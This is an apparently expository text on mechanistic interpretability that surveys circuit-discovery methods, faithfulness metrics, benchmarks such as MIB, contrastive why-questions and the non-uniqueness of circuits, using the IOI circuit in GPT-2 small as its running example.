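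Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed much of this problem with a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the simplified example, five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) have gradients of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2. The estimated effect is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, much closer to the true value of −1, and more points would bring it closer still. The real method blends the two input prompts and computes the activations from each blend.

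Learned pruning treats the choice of edges as a training problem. In the version by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, the model's weights stay fixed and each edge has an adjustable number z between 0 and 1. The edge carries

z · (normal activation) + (1 − z) · (contrasting activation)

Training adjusts all the z values together to keep the model's predictions while pushing as many z values as possible to zero. After training, the method rounds each z to 0 or 1. On GPT-2 small, it matched the faithfulness of earlier methods with fewer than half the edges. On CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, it found circuits of roughly 1,500 edges for evaluating true-or-false expressions.

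None of these methods explains what a circuit's components do. Conmy and colleagues left that interpretation to the researcher, as a separate step after the search. Researchers can still learn something from a subgraph without labels. Bhaskar and colleagues found one CodeLlama circuit for prompts that give instructions and another for prompts that give worked examples. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each worked well on the other's prompts. This suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both cases, but it doesn't show what that mechanism does.

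### One circuit, three scores

Early studies often judged an automated method by how much its circuit overlapped with one that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that overlap can be high even when the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour poorly, and recommended measuring faithfulness directly. The usual formula is

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of the behaviour, such as the average logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else in the model replaced, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than ∅, and 1 means it matches the full model on this measure.

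Wang and colleagues' circuit had an average logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. If the empty circuit's average logit difference, m(∅), is 0, the score is 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87. If m(∅) is 1, the score is 2.10 / 2.56, or 0.82. Scores can exceed 1, for example when a circuit omits parts that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers.

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers average over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. If researchers average the logit differences first, both come to 2.5, so the circuit seems to recover 100%. If they score each prompt first, the circuit recovers 75% and 200%, which averages 137.5%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the second method gave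 the IOI circuit substantially higher scores. They also found large differences between individual prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it badly on many prompts.

The choice of replacement has an especially large effect. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), a study mainly of whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes, Zhang, Geng and colleagues scored the same 26 heads under three rules.

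| Rule | What replaces a removed head's output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | Its average over 128 three-name sentences | 0.956 |
| Resample ablation | Its value on one three-name sentence | 0.644 |
| Optimal ablation | A constant, trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible | 0.906 |

All three rows use the same circuit and model. The score is probably low under resampling because the removed heads now supply details from another sentence, including other people's names, which interfere with the answer. An average has no such details. Mean ablation can also vary in the number of sentences averaged. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rises with the number of sentences, which may explain part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.956.

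One response is to look for the correct rule for replacing activations. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because it uses values that the network produces, whereas an average may be unlike any of them. Miller and colleagues argue instead that the rule helps to define the task. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. The program reports the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, and one edge serves only to tell a later part of the model each character's position. Resampling makes this edge seem unnecessary because the replacement activation, taken from another input, carries the same position information, while replacing the activation with zero removes that information and makes the edge seem essential. Three search methods had appeared to miss part of the circuit because they used resampling while the reference circuit assumed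 zeros. When the reference circuit was also based on resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if the goal is only to explain how the model picks the right one. This distinction does not explain the difference between 0.956 and 0.644, because mean and resample ablation both preserve information that is the same in every sentence. The lower score suggests that the circuit works well only when the rest of the model does not interfere.

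A circuit can also be faithful but incomplete, missing other routes to the same answer. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the removal should affect both equally. The smaller circuit failed even simple versions of this test, such as removing whole groups of heads. The 26-head circuit passed for random sets and whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently.

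### Attribution graphs

The IOI circuit is made of whole attention heads, which may do many unrelated jobs on other text. Lindsey and colleagues traced the step through Texas with smaller units, using a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a transcoder, a network trained to take the same input as a block of neurons and reproduce its output using sparse features. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later block. They replaced all the model's neurons with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model.

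Run without correction, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Small errors in one layer change the inputs to the next, so they accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a corrected version for each prompt they studied. They added back the transcoder's error at each point and fixed the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values in the original model. The corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

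With these values fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If two earlier features have activations of 2 and 3, and their weights to a later feature are 0.5 and −0.1, they contribute 1 and −0.3. The later feature receives 0.7 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the words of the prompt to the output. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a made-up organisation, the model continued with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and from there to the output.

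The exact match on one prompt can make the stand-in seem more faithful than it is, because the match depends on corrections that the graph includes but does not explain. They appear as error nodes with nothing leading into them. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training transcoders of this kind, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 on two smaller open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which means that roughly a fifth of the influence on the output passes through error nodes.

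Attribution graphs also show what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why it attended to that word. In the acronym example, "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was on the attention patterns, which they had fixed. This omission would matter more for the IOI sentence, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention could show the model copying "Mary" without showing why it did not copy "John".

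Researchers lose further detail when they prune the graph to make it readable. Typical settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

Even a complete graph would describe the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues check for this by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations. These tests are the most important evidence for any particular graph, including the one for Dallas. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether transcoders make the best replacement models. Replacement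 models built from the original's own neurons, with small trained corrections, stayed closer to the original's predictions than transcoders did. Part of this advantage probably comes from the corrections, whose training rewarded matching those predictions.

### Where circuit benchmarks stand

The many choices of rule, size and measure made it hard to tell whether a new search method was better than an old one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It fixes the contrasting prompts and covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method is used to find circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of each circuit.

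Two numbers summarise the results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits score exactly 1 at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. If they all score 1.5, its CPR improves to 1.5 but its CMD worsens to 0.5. CPR is therefore better for finding the parts that help a model get the right answer, and CMD is better for explaining what the model does.

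EAP-IG did best overall in the original tests. Measuring each edge's effect exactly is much slower and did not always give better circuits, partly because the effect of removing two edges together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Three teams submitted eight methods to a later competition on the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report gains from averaging the scores of several methods and from discarding edges whose effect changes sign between samples. One combined method reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 small, so its circuits favoured the correct name far more strongly than the model does.

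*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduced a search method that accounts for interactions between parts, and its results show how much the choice of metric matters. A rival method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model. On 1 − CMD, summed over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, the new method scored 9.1 and the rival 1.0.

Neither number measures whether a circuit is correct. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Benchmark designers instead train small transformers to follow a known program and check whether a method finds the edges the program uses. MIB includes one such model for IOI. Given one edge from the true circuit and one from outside it, the best method ranked the true one higher 81% of the time, where guessing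 would give 50%. It is unclear how well such results apply to models that were not trained to follow a known program.

Published circuits are also a poor test of AI agents that search for circuits, because an agent may remember the circuit from the literature instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the IOI circuit, which includes its name movers, its S-inhibition heads and the positions of two induction heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes the standard methods easier to run by collecting thirteen search algorithms and six diagnostics in one library, so researchers can compare several on their own data.

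CPR and CMD don't measure whether an explanation correctly describes what a part does. A separate track of MIB comes closer to measuring this. It supplies an algorithm, and a method has to find the matching values inside the model. For two-digit addition, one of the algorithm's variables is 1 when a one is carried, as in 17 + 25, and 0 otherwise, as in 30 + 47. If we run the model on 17 + 25 but swap in the value from 30 + 47, the algorithm predicts 32 instead of 42. With the best method, distributed alignment search, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 65% of such tests. In the other 35%, the method may have missed where the model stores the carry, or the model may not add by carrying.

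## Stating what is to be explained

For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues separated the question of why GPT-2 small continues with a name at all from the question of why it picks "Mary" over "John". A set of heads that explains one may not help explain the other. Ordinary why-questions have the same ambiguity, which philosophers of science analysed long before anyone looked for circuits.

### Why this and not that

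The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The person asking may want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he chose the apple over another fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he chose the apple over another fruit. Van Fraassen concluded that a why-question has the form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives called the contrast class. People rarely state the contrast class because the context usually makes it obvious.

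The contrast class can determine whether there is any answer at all. Paresis is a late complication that only some people with untreated syphilis develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, "he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. But if every member of his country club has also had untreated syphilis, his syphilis does not explain why he has paresis when the other members do not.

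A question also needs a relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer. In an example van Fraassen takes from Norwood Russell Hanson, a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. These answers do not simply combine into a more complete one, because the planner holds the vehicle fixed and asks what would have happened on a different road, while the carriage-builder holds the road fixed and asks what would have happened with different brakes.

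On van Fraassen's pragmatic view, an omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the information needed to answer any why-question but no explanation, because no why-question would arise for it. Someone who has every weight of a neural network is in a similar position. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict relevance relations, so on his account nearly any fact could explain any other. The objection has less force for neural networks, because researchers can intervene on a component and check whether the contrast changes.

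In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig asked why a language model predicts one word instead of another. In their example, a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and a scoring method rates how much each input word contributed. Without such a contrast, these methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". The important word was "dog" when they asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when they asked why it chose "barking" instead of "walking".

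*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) shows how such a question becomes a calculation. The method takes the logit of the chosen word minus the logit of the alternative, and works out how much each input token contributed to the difference. With invented numbers, the contributions might be:

| Input word | To "barking" | To "crying" | To "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
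|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| from | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The word "from" contributes most to "barking", but it contributes equally to the alternatives, so it explains neither contrast. Both explanations are correct, although they concern the same output. Similarly, in the Dallas experiment, one group of features explains why the model chose "Austin" over other state capitals, and another explains why it chose a capital over other words.

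### Prompts, labels and a measure of success

A circuit study rarely states its question as a contrast, but its design implies one. Zhang and colleagues describe a task as three choices: a set of prompts, a rule that gives the correct answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. For IOI, these are the template sentences, the rule that the unrepeated name is correct, and the logit difference between the two names. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out in the subtraction, including whatever makes the model expect a name. The study's question is therefore why the model favors Mary over John.

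Zhang and colleagues make the contrast class explicit by scoring a fixed list of candidate answers. The list has two names for IOI and the whole numbers from 0 to 99 for subtraction. They define the model's choice as the candidate with the highest logit, even if some word outside the list scores higher.

Researchers have good reason to decide what they are explaining before they look at the results. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) makes this argument about explanations in which a language model gives reasons for a person's decision. Such an explanation might target the person's preferences, the rule they followed or the information they attended to, and each calls for different evidence. If nobody names the target, an account that mentions loss aversion, attention and social norms may get credit for whichever of them later fits the data. The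 same problem arises with circuits if researchers test how a model performs a task and then present the result as an explanation of everything the model does on those prompts.

### When the model is wrong

The rule for correct answers describes the task, but a circuit is supposed to explain the model, and the model sometimes gets the task wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce these mistakes. They compared each circuit's choice with the model's choice, and calculated two rates:

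- **Correct agreement** is how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model on prompts that the model gets right.
- **Error agreement** is how often the circuit gives the same wrong answer as the model on prompts that the model gets wrong.

A single overall rate would hide most of the problem. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would match it 99.1% of the time without reproducing one error. With mean ablation, the four IOI circuits gave these results:

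| How researchers found the circuit | Size | Faithfulness score | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The indirect object identification (IOI) task has only two candidate answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of GPT-2 small's errors gives the right answer. The 26-head circuit does this for about 85% of the model's errors, and is slightly more accurate overall than the model it is meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues set all three automated searches to match the model's output probabilities rather than the correct answers, including on prompts the model gets wrong.

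The gap between how often a circuit reproduces a model's correct answers and how often it reproduces the model's errors varies between tasks and settings, and a smaller gap is not always an improvement. In one task, a four-layer model has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function, and it is wrong on about 35% of prompts. An EAP-IG circuit for this task reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, so the gap disappeared, but the circuit failed to reproduce about a third of the correct answers. For a hand-found circuit on the same task, switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

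One possible cause is that errors are too rare to influence the search. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where errors made up 38.4% of the prompts used to find a circuit in Gemma 2 2B. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. They also reran ACDC on IOI with half of the total weight on errors. Average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Correct answers are over a hundred times as common as errors in IOI, so on the 100,000 test prompts the reweighting would match about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

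Another possible cause is that errors are close calls, in which a small disturbance could change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct prompt on which the model's top two candidates were about as far apart as they were on the error. Closeness accounted for the gap in some settings. On the hard science questions, a Llama 3.1 8B circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct choices, but only 46.7% of the equally close ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. Closeness explains little of the gap for IOI, where the hand-found circuit still matched 94.9% of the paired correct prompts and only 14.8% of the errors.

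### Sixty-three additions to the IOI circuit

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. They considered adding any attention head at any of 25 kinds of token position, such as the first name or the last word. At each step, they used gradients to shortlist additions, then tested those exactly. Their search rewarded error agreement and penalised size and any substantial loss of correct agreement. It added 63 combinations of head and position.

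On 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 errors, the added heads raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% (137 more errors matched) and lowered correct agreement from 99.34% to 98.93% (106 fewer correct answers matched). Adding any heads at all might have produced part of this improvement, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random additions with the same structure, which reached between 17% and 41% error agreement. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, with a similar loss of correct agreement, reached 20.4%. The selected heads therefore do more than make the circuit larger or less accurate.

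Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions produce some of the errors. In a sentence where Courtney gives a bone to Sara, information about the object changes the signals that S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which then attend to "Courtney". When they copied the altered signals into the original circuit, it reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When they replaced the object's contribution with that of "snack", the extended circuit gave the right answer on 107 of the 137. They don't know which property of the object matters. A separate route starts in the first layer, where five heads change the representation of the correct name so that the name movers retrieve it less strongly. This route reproduced 35 of the errors.

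The original circuit is thus a good account of how GPT-2 small prefers the recipient in the cases where it does. It does not explain why the model chooses "Courtney" in some sentences, and it would usually mislead anyone who used it to predict when the model will fail. The extended circuit accounts for the failures better, but the evidence for it comes from one task and from sentences built on the same templates. Even a perfect match on errors would not prove that a circuit uses the model's own mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues call this test necessary but not sufficient.

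### Several mechanisms under one task name

The choice of prompts can also mislead, because researchers usually assume that a model handles every prompt in a task the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. They ran a standard search, EAP-IG, on an equal mix of prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains.

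| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

These scores are for Llama 3.1 8B, with each circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The circuit from the mixture scores well on both, and its scores don't indicate that it combines two mechanisms. Its edges suggest that it does, since 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

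The search combines mechanisms because it averages each edge's importance over all prompts. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half gets the same average as an edge that scores 0.5 on every prompt. Both may enter the circuit, and the average does not show which edges matter on which prompts.

Researchers would not normally mix addition with questions about boxes, so Rai and colleagues looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with two or three people, and found a circuit for each variant. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models, running each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and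 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs are harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, as a method for adding three numbers may include a method for adding two. The edges also differ less than the scores, with a median overlap between circuits of 45% where neither transferred and 54% where both did.

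Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method records which edges matter for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar records, and finds a circuit for each cluster. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For the 7 pairs, clustering largely separated the two variants, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping. Within a single task, the researchers had to tell the method how many clusters to form. As Rai and colleagues say, the clusters are useful guesses about where mechanisms differ, but someone still has to say what the prompts in a cluster have in common.

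### Circuits for a single prompt

A researcher can avoid averaging by explaining one answer to one prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Dallas with a replacement model. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) search the original model directly for circuits that each explain one answer. Their main examples are multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, answered by Llama 3.2 1B, which has 386,713 edges.

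The usual faithfulness score behaves badly on single prompts. It divides by the difference between the model's performance on the real prompt and on an altered one, and for a single question this difference can be tiny. Wu and Barez measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. On one marketing question the model scored −0.04, or −0.16 on the altered question, and a circuit scored 0.10. The usual score for this circuit is 2.15. They replaced it with normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

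NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − altered|, 1)

Here the circuit's performance differs from the model's by 0.14, which is more than the 0.12 difference between the real question and the altered one, so NDF is 0. A circuit that matches the model exactly scores 1, and outperforming the model lowers the score as much as underperforming it by the same amount.

Standard search methods also did poorly on single prompts, because noise in the estimated importance of edges doesn't average out as it does over many prompts. Wu and Barez generated nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit from each paraphrase and from the original, and kept the one of the ten that best matched the model on the original. For MMLU, these circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total. Without paraphrases, the search needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same NDF.

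The best of ten circuits could match the model by luck. Wu and Barez offer two pieces of evidence against this. For one IOI sentence, the ten circuits and a circuit for the whole task had 500 edges each, and all of them shared 66. This suggests a common core, but a small one from a single sentence. The second test used 32 sentences on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias. Removing gender-related features found in the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit. In probabilities, the reductions were 0.063 and 0.011, from an initial bias of 0.54. Circuits with a higher NDF therefore seem to contain parts that matter more for the answer, although those parts account for only a small part of the bias.

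If paraphrases of one question can yield quite different circuits, then finding different circuits for two task variants is not enough to show that their mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues reduced this problem by using 600 prompts for each variant and counting a failure to transfer only when it exceeded their estimate of the noise.

### From "a circuit" to "the circuit"

Once researchers have stated a target, they need evidence of the right kind for it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort claims by the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

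- **Association.** Certain activations predict whether the model refuses. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the effect of that change on the prompts tested, but not about new ways of tricking the model.
- **Counterfactual.** On one prompt where someone tricked the model into complying, a particular change would have made it refuse. This supports a claim about that run only.

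Van Fraassen gives a simple example of mistaking association for explanation. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so if someone took it, recovery is much more likely than continued illness. But taking vitamin C does not explain the recovery if the person would have recovered anyway.

Some counterfactual claims about language models seem easier to verify than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, but researchers can rerun a network exactly, so they can check whether a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt. It is much harder to check whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful, because researchers must first establish which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

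Evidence from interventions is often overstated. A patching experiment can show that changing some components is enough to shift the output without showing that the behaviour depends on them. When Wang and colleagues removed the IOI name movers, for example, other heads took over. Another overstatement is to treat an effect on one set of prompts as a fact about the model in general. Labels have a similar weakness. If all the honest texts in a comparison are also more formal than the dishonest ones, the same feature could be labelled "honesty" or "formality". Joshi and colleagues therefore assign a label to a feature together with the examples used to choose that label.

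More interventions of the same kind may not justify the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit". A search that finds a subgraph reproducing a behaviour proves that at least one exists. Calling it "the circuit" implies that there are no others, or that any others are equivalent in some stated sense. Researchers would have to rule out alternatives to show this, and other work has found several circuits with little overlap for the same task.

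To estimate how common such overstatements are, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Claude Opus 4.5, under human supervision, compared the level of evidence that each claim's method provides with the level the claim's wording implies. The wording was stronger than the evidence for 53.5% of claims, and the rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery. But when seven language models repeated the classification, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%, and the result depends heavily on how one reads a few verbs. For example, the codebook treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, whereas the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors lists "X encodes Y" under association. They stress that the rate measures how readers could interpret the wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

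Authors who follow the checklist name the quantity they measured, the alternatives they have not ruled out and the cases their claim covers. For the IOI circuit, they might write: "In two-name sentences from 15 templates, 26 heads are enough to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the recipient's name over the giver's, as long as the neuron blocks keep running and the other heads' outputs are replaced by their averages over three-name sentences. Other sets of heads might do the same, and these 26 reproduce few of the model's mistakes."

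## Different circuits for the same behaviour

Suppose a second set of heads reproduced GPT-2 small's preference for the recipient's name just as accurately as the 26 IOI heads do. Every measurement of the first circuit would still be correct, but researchers would have no grounds for calling either circuit the explanation. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value, given the statistical model's assumptions. If we can observe only that two numbers sum to 10, they could be 4 and 6 or 3 and 7, and observing the sum again will not help.

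In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to interpretability. They call a behaviour's explanation identifiable if exactly one explanation meets the stated criteria. They count two explanations as conflicting only if both explain the same behaviour and use the same strategy for simplifying the network, but differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out. A coarse account and a detailed account of the same network can therefore both be right.

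### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could list its circuits exhaustively. They followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger models:

- **Where, then what.** Find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI.
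- **What, then where.** Start with an algorithm, then look for values in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do.

For the first strategy, they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. It did so perfectly for 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its inputs. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in all.

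For the second strategy, they tried two algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then requires both conditions. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then accepts either. Both matched the network perfectly under every intervention, and together they fitted in 159 different places in the network.

One neuron can have several readings. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible combinations. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. If we allowed three values, we would say it computes a sum, so part of the number of possible explanations comes from allowing only two. Near-duplicates increase that number further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)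 points out that adding an idle variable to a faithful circuit produces another faithful circuit. But the two XOR algorithms are not near-duplicates, since they compute different intermediate results.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The number of possible circuits grows much faster than the network itself, so there is no obvious reason for the problem to disappear with size. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had made those layers only three neurons wide.

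However, training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. A network that learns more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternative circuits. We cannot tell from experiments on tiny networks which effect is stronger in language models, which are much larger but also learn far more tasks.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used learned pruning in which removed edges carry zero, so average activations elsewhere cannot contribute to the circuit's performance. After finding one IOI circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty on the edges it had used. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both preferred the correct name on every test sentence. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either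 circuit, or 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges.

On eight other tasks, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. When Chen and colleagues ran the IOI search 20 times, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. Overlap was much higher when they compared components instead of edges, so the circuits differ mainly in how they connect the same heads and neuron blocks.

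The 11 common edges reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of them reached 86.7%. These three form a single path from the input, through the first block of neurons, to one late attention head and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The three edges probably succeed because the head, with its other inputs cut off, spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. The giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once, so the head would lower the logit of the giver's name more. If so, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by a very different mechanism from the one Wang and colleagues described, and the two cannot be distinguished by accuracy alone.

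Chen and colleagues conclude that no edge is indispensable, which is true of single edges. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy until they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched each order separately.

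### Why near-equal outputs give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why such alternatives should exist. It assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, so a circuit's logits are a baseline plus the sum of its edges' contributions. Many different circuits then have almost the same logits. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten edges from 20. If we divide the range of possible logits into 1,000 narrow bins, at least one bin must contain 185 or more of these circuits, and their logits differ by no more than the width of the bin. If a bin contains enough circuits, two of them must also share few edges.

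The second step uses the decision margin, the gap between the logits of the model's top answer and the runner-up. Suppose the correct name leads by 1. If no logit changes by more than 0.4, the correct name still leads by at least 0.2. In general, the top answer stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the margin. Two circuits with slightly different logits can therefore make identical predictions.

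The proof makes strong assumptions. It leaves out normalisation (the rescaling of activations), treats the network as linear over the range of changes that pruning causes, and assumes that a pruned circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. The counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, so their agreement with the model comes from this last assumption.

The counting condition is also hard to meet on realistic sets of prompts. In the proof, GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts (12 heads and one block of neurons in each of 12 layers), so there are fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. Each IOI prompt adds at least two logits to match, and each logit at least doubles the number of bins. With 78 prompts there are at least 2¹⁵⁶ bins, so counting no longer guarantees that two circuits share one. The theorem therefore shows how alternative circuits can arise,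 but the evidence that GPT-2 small has them comes from the experiments.

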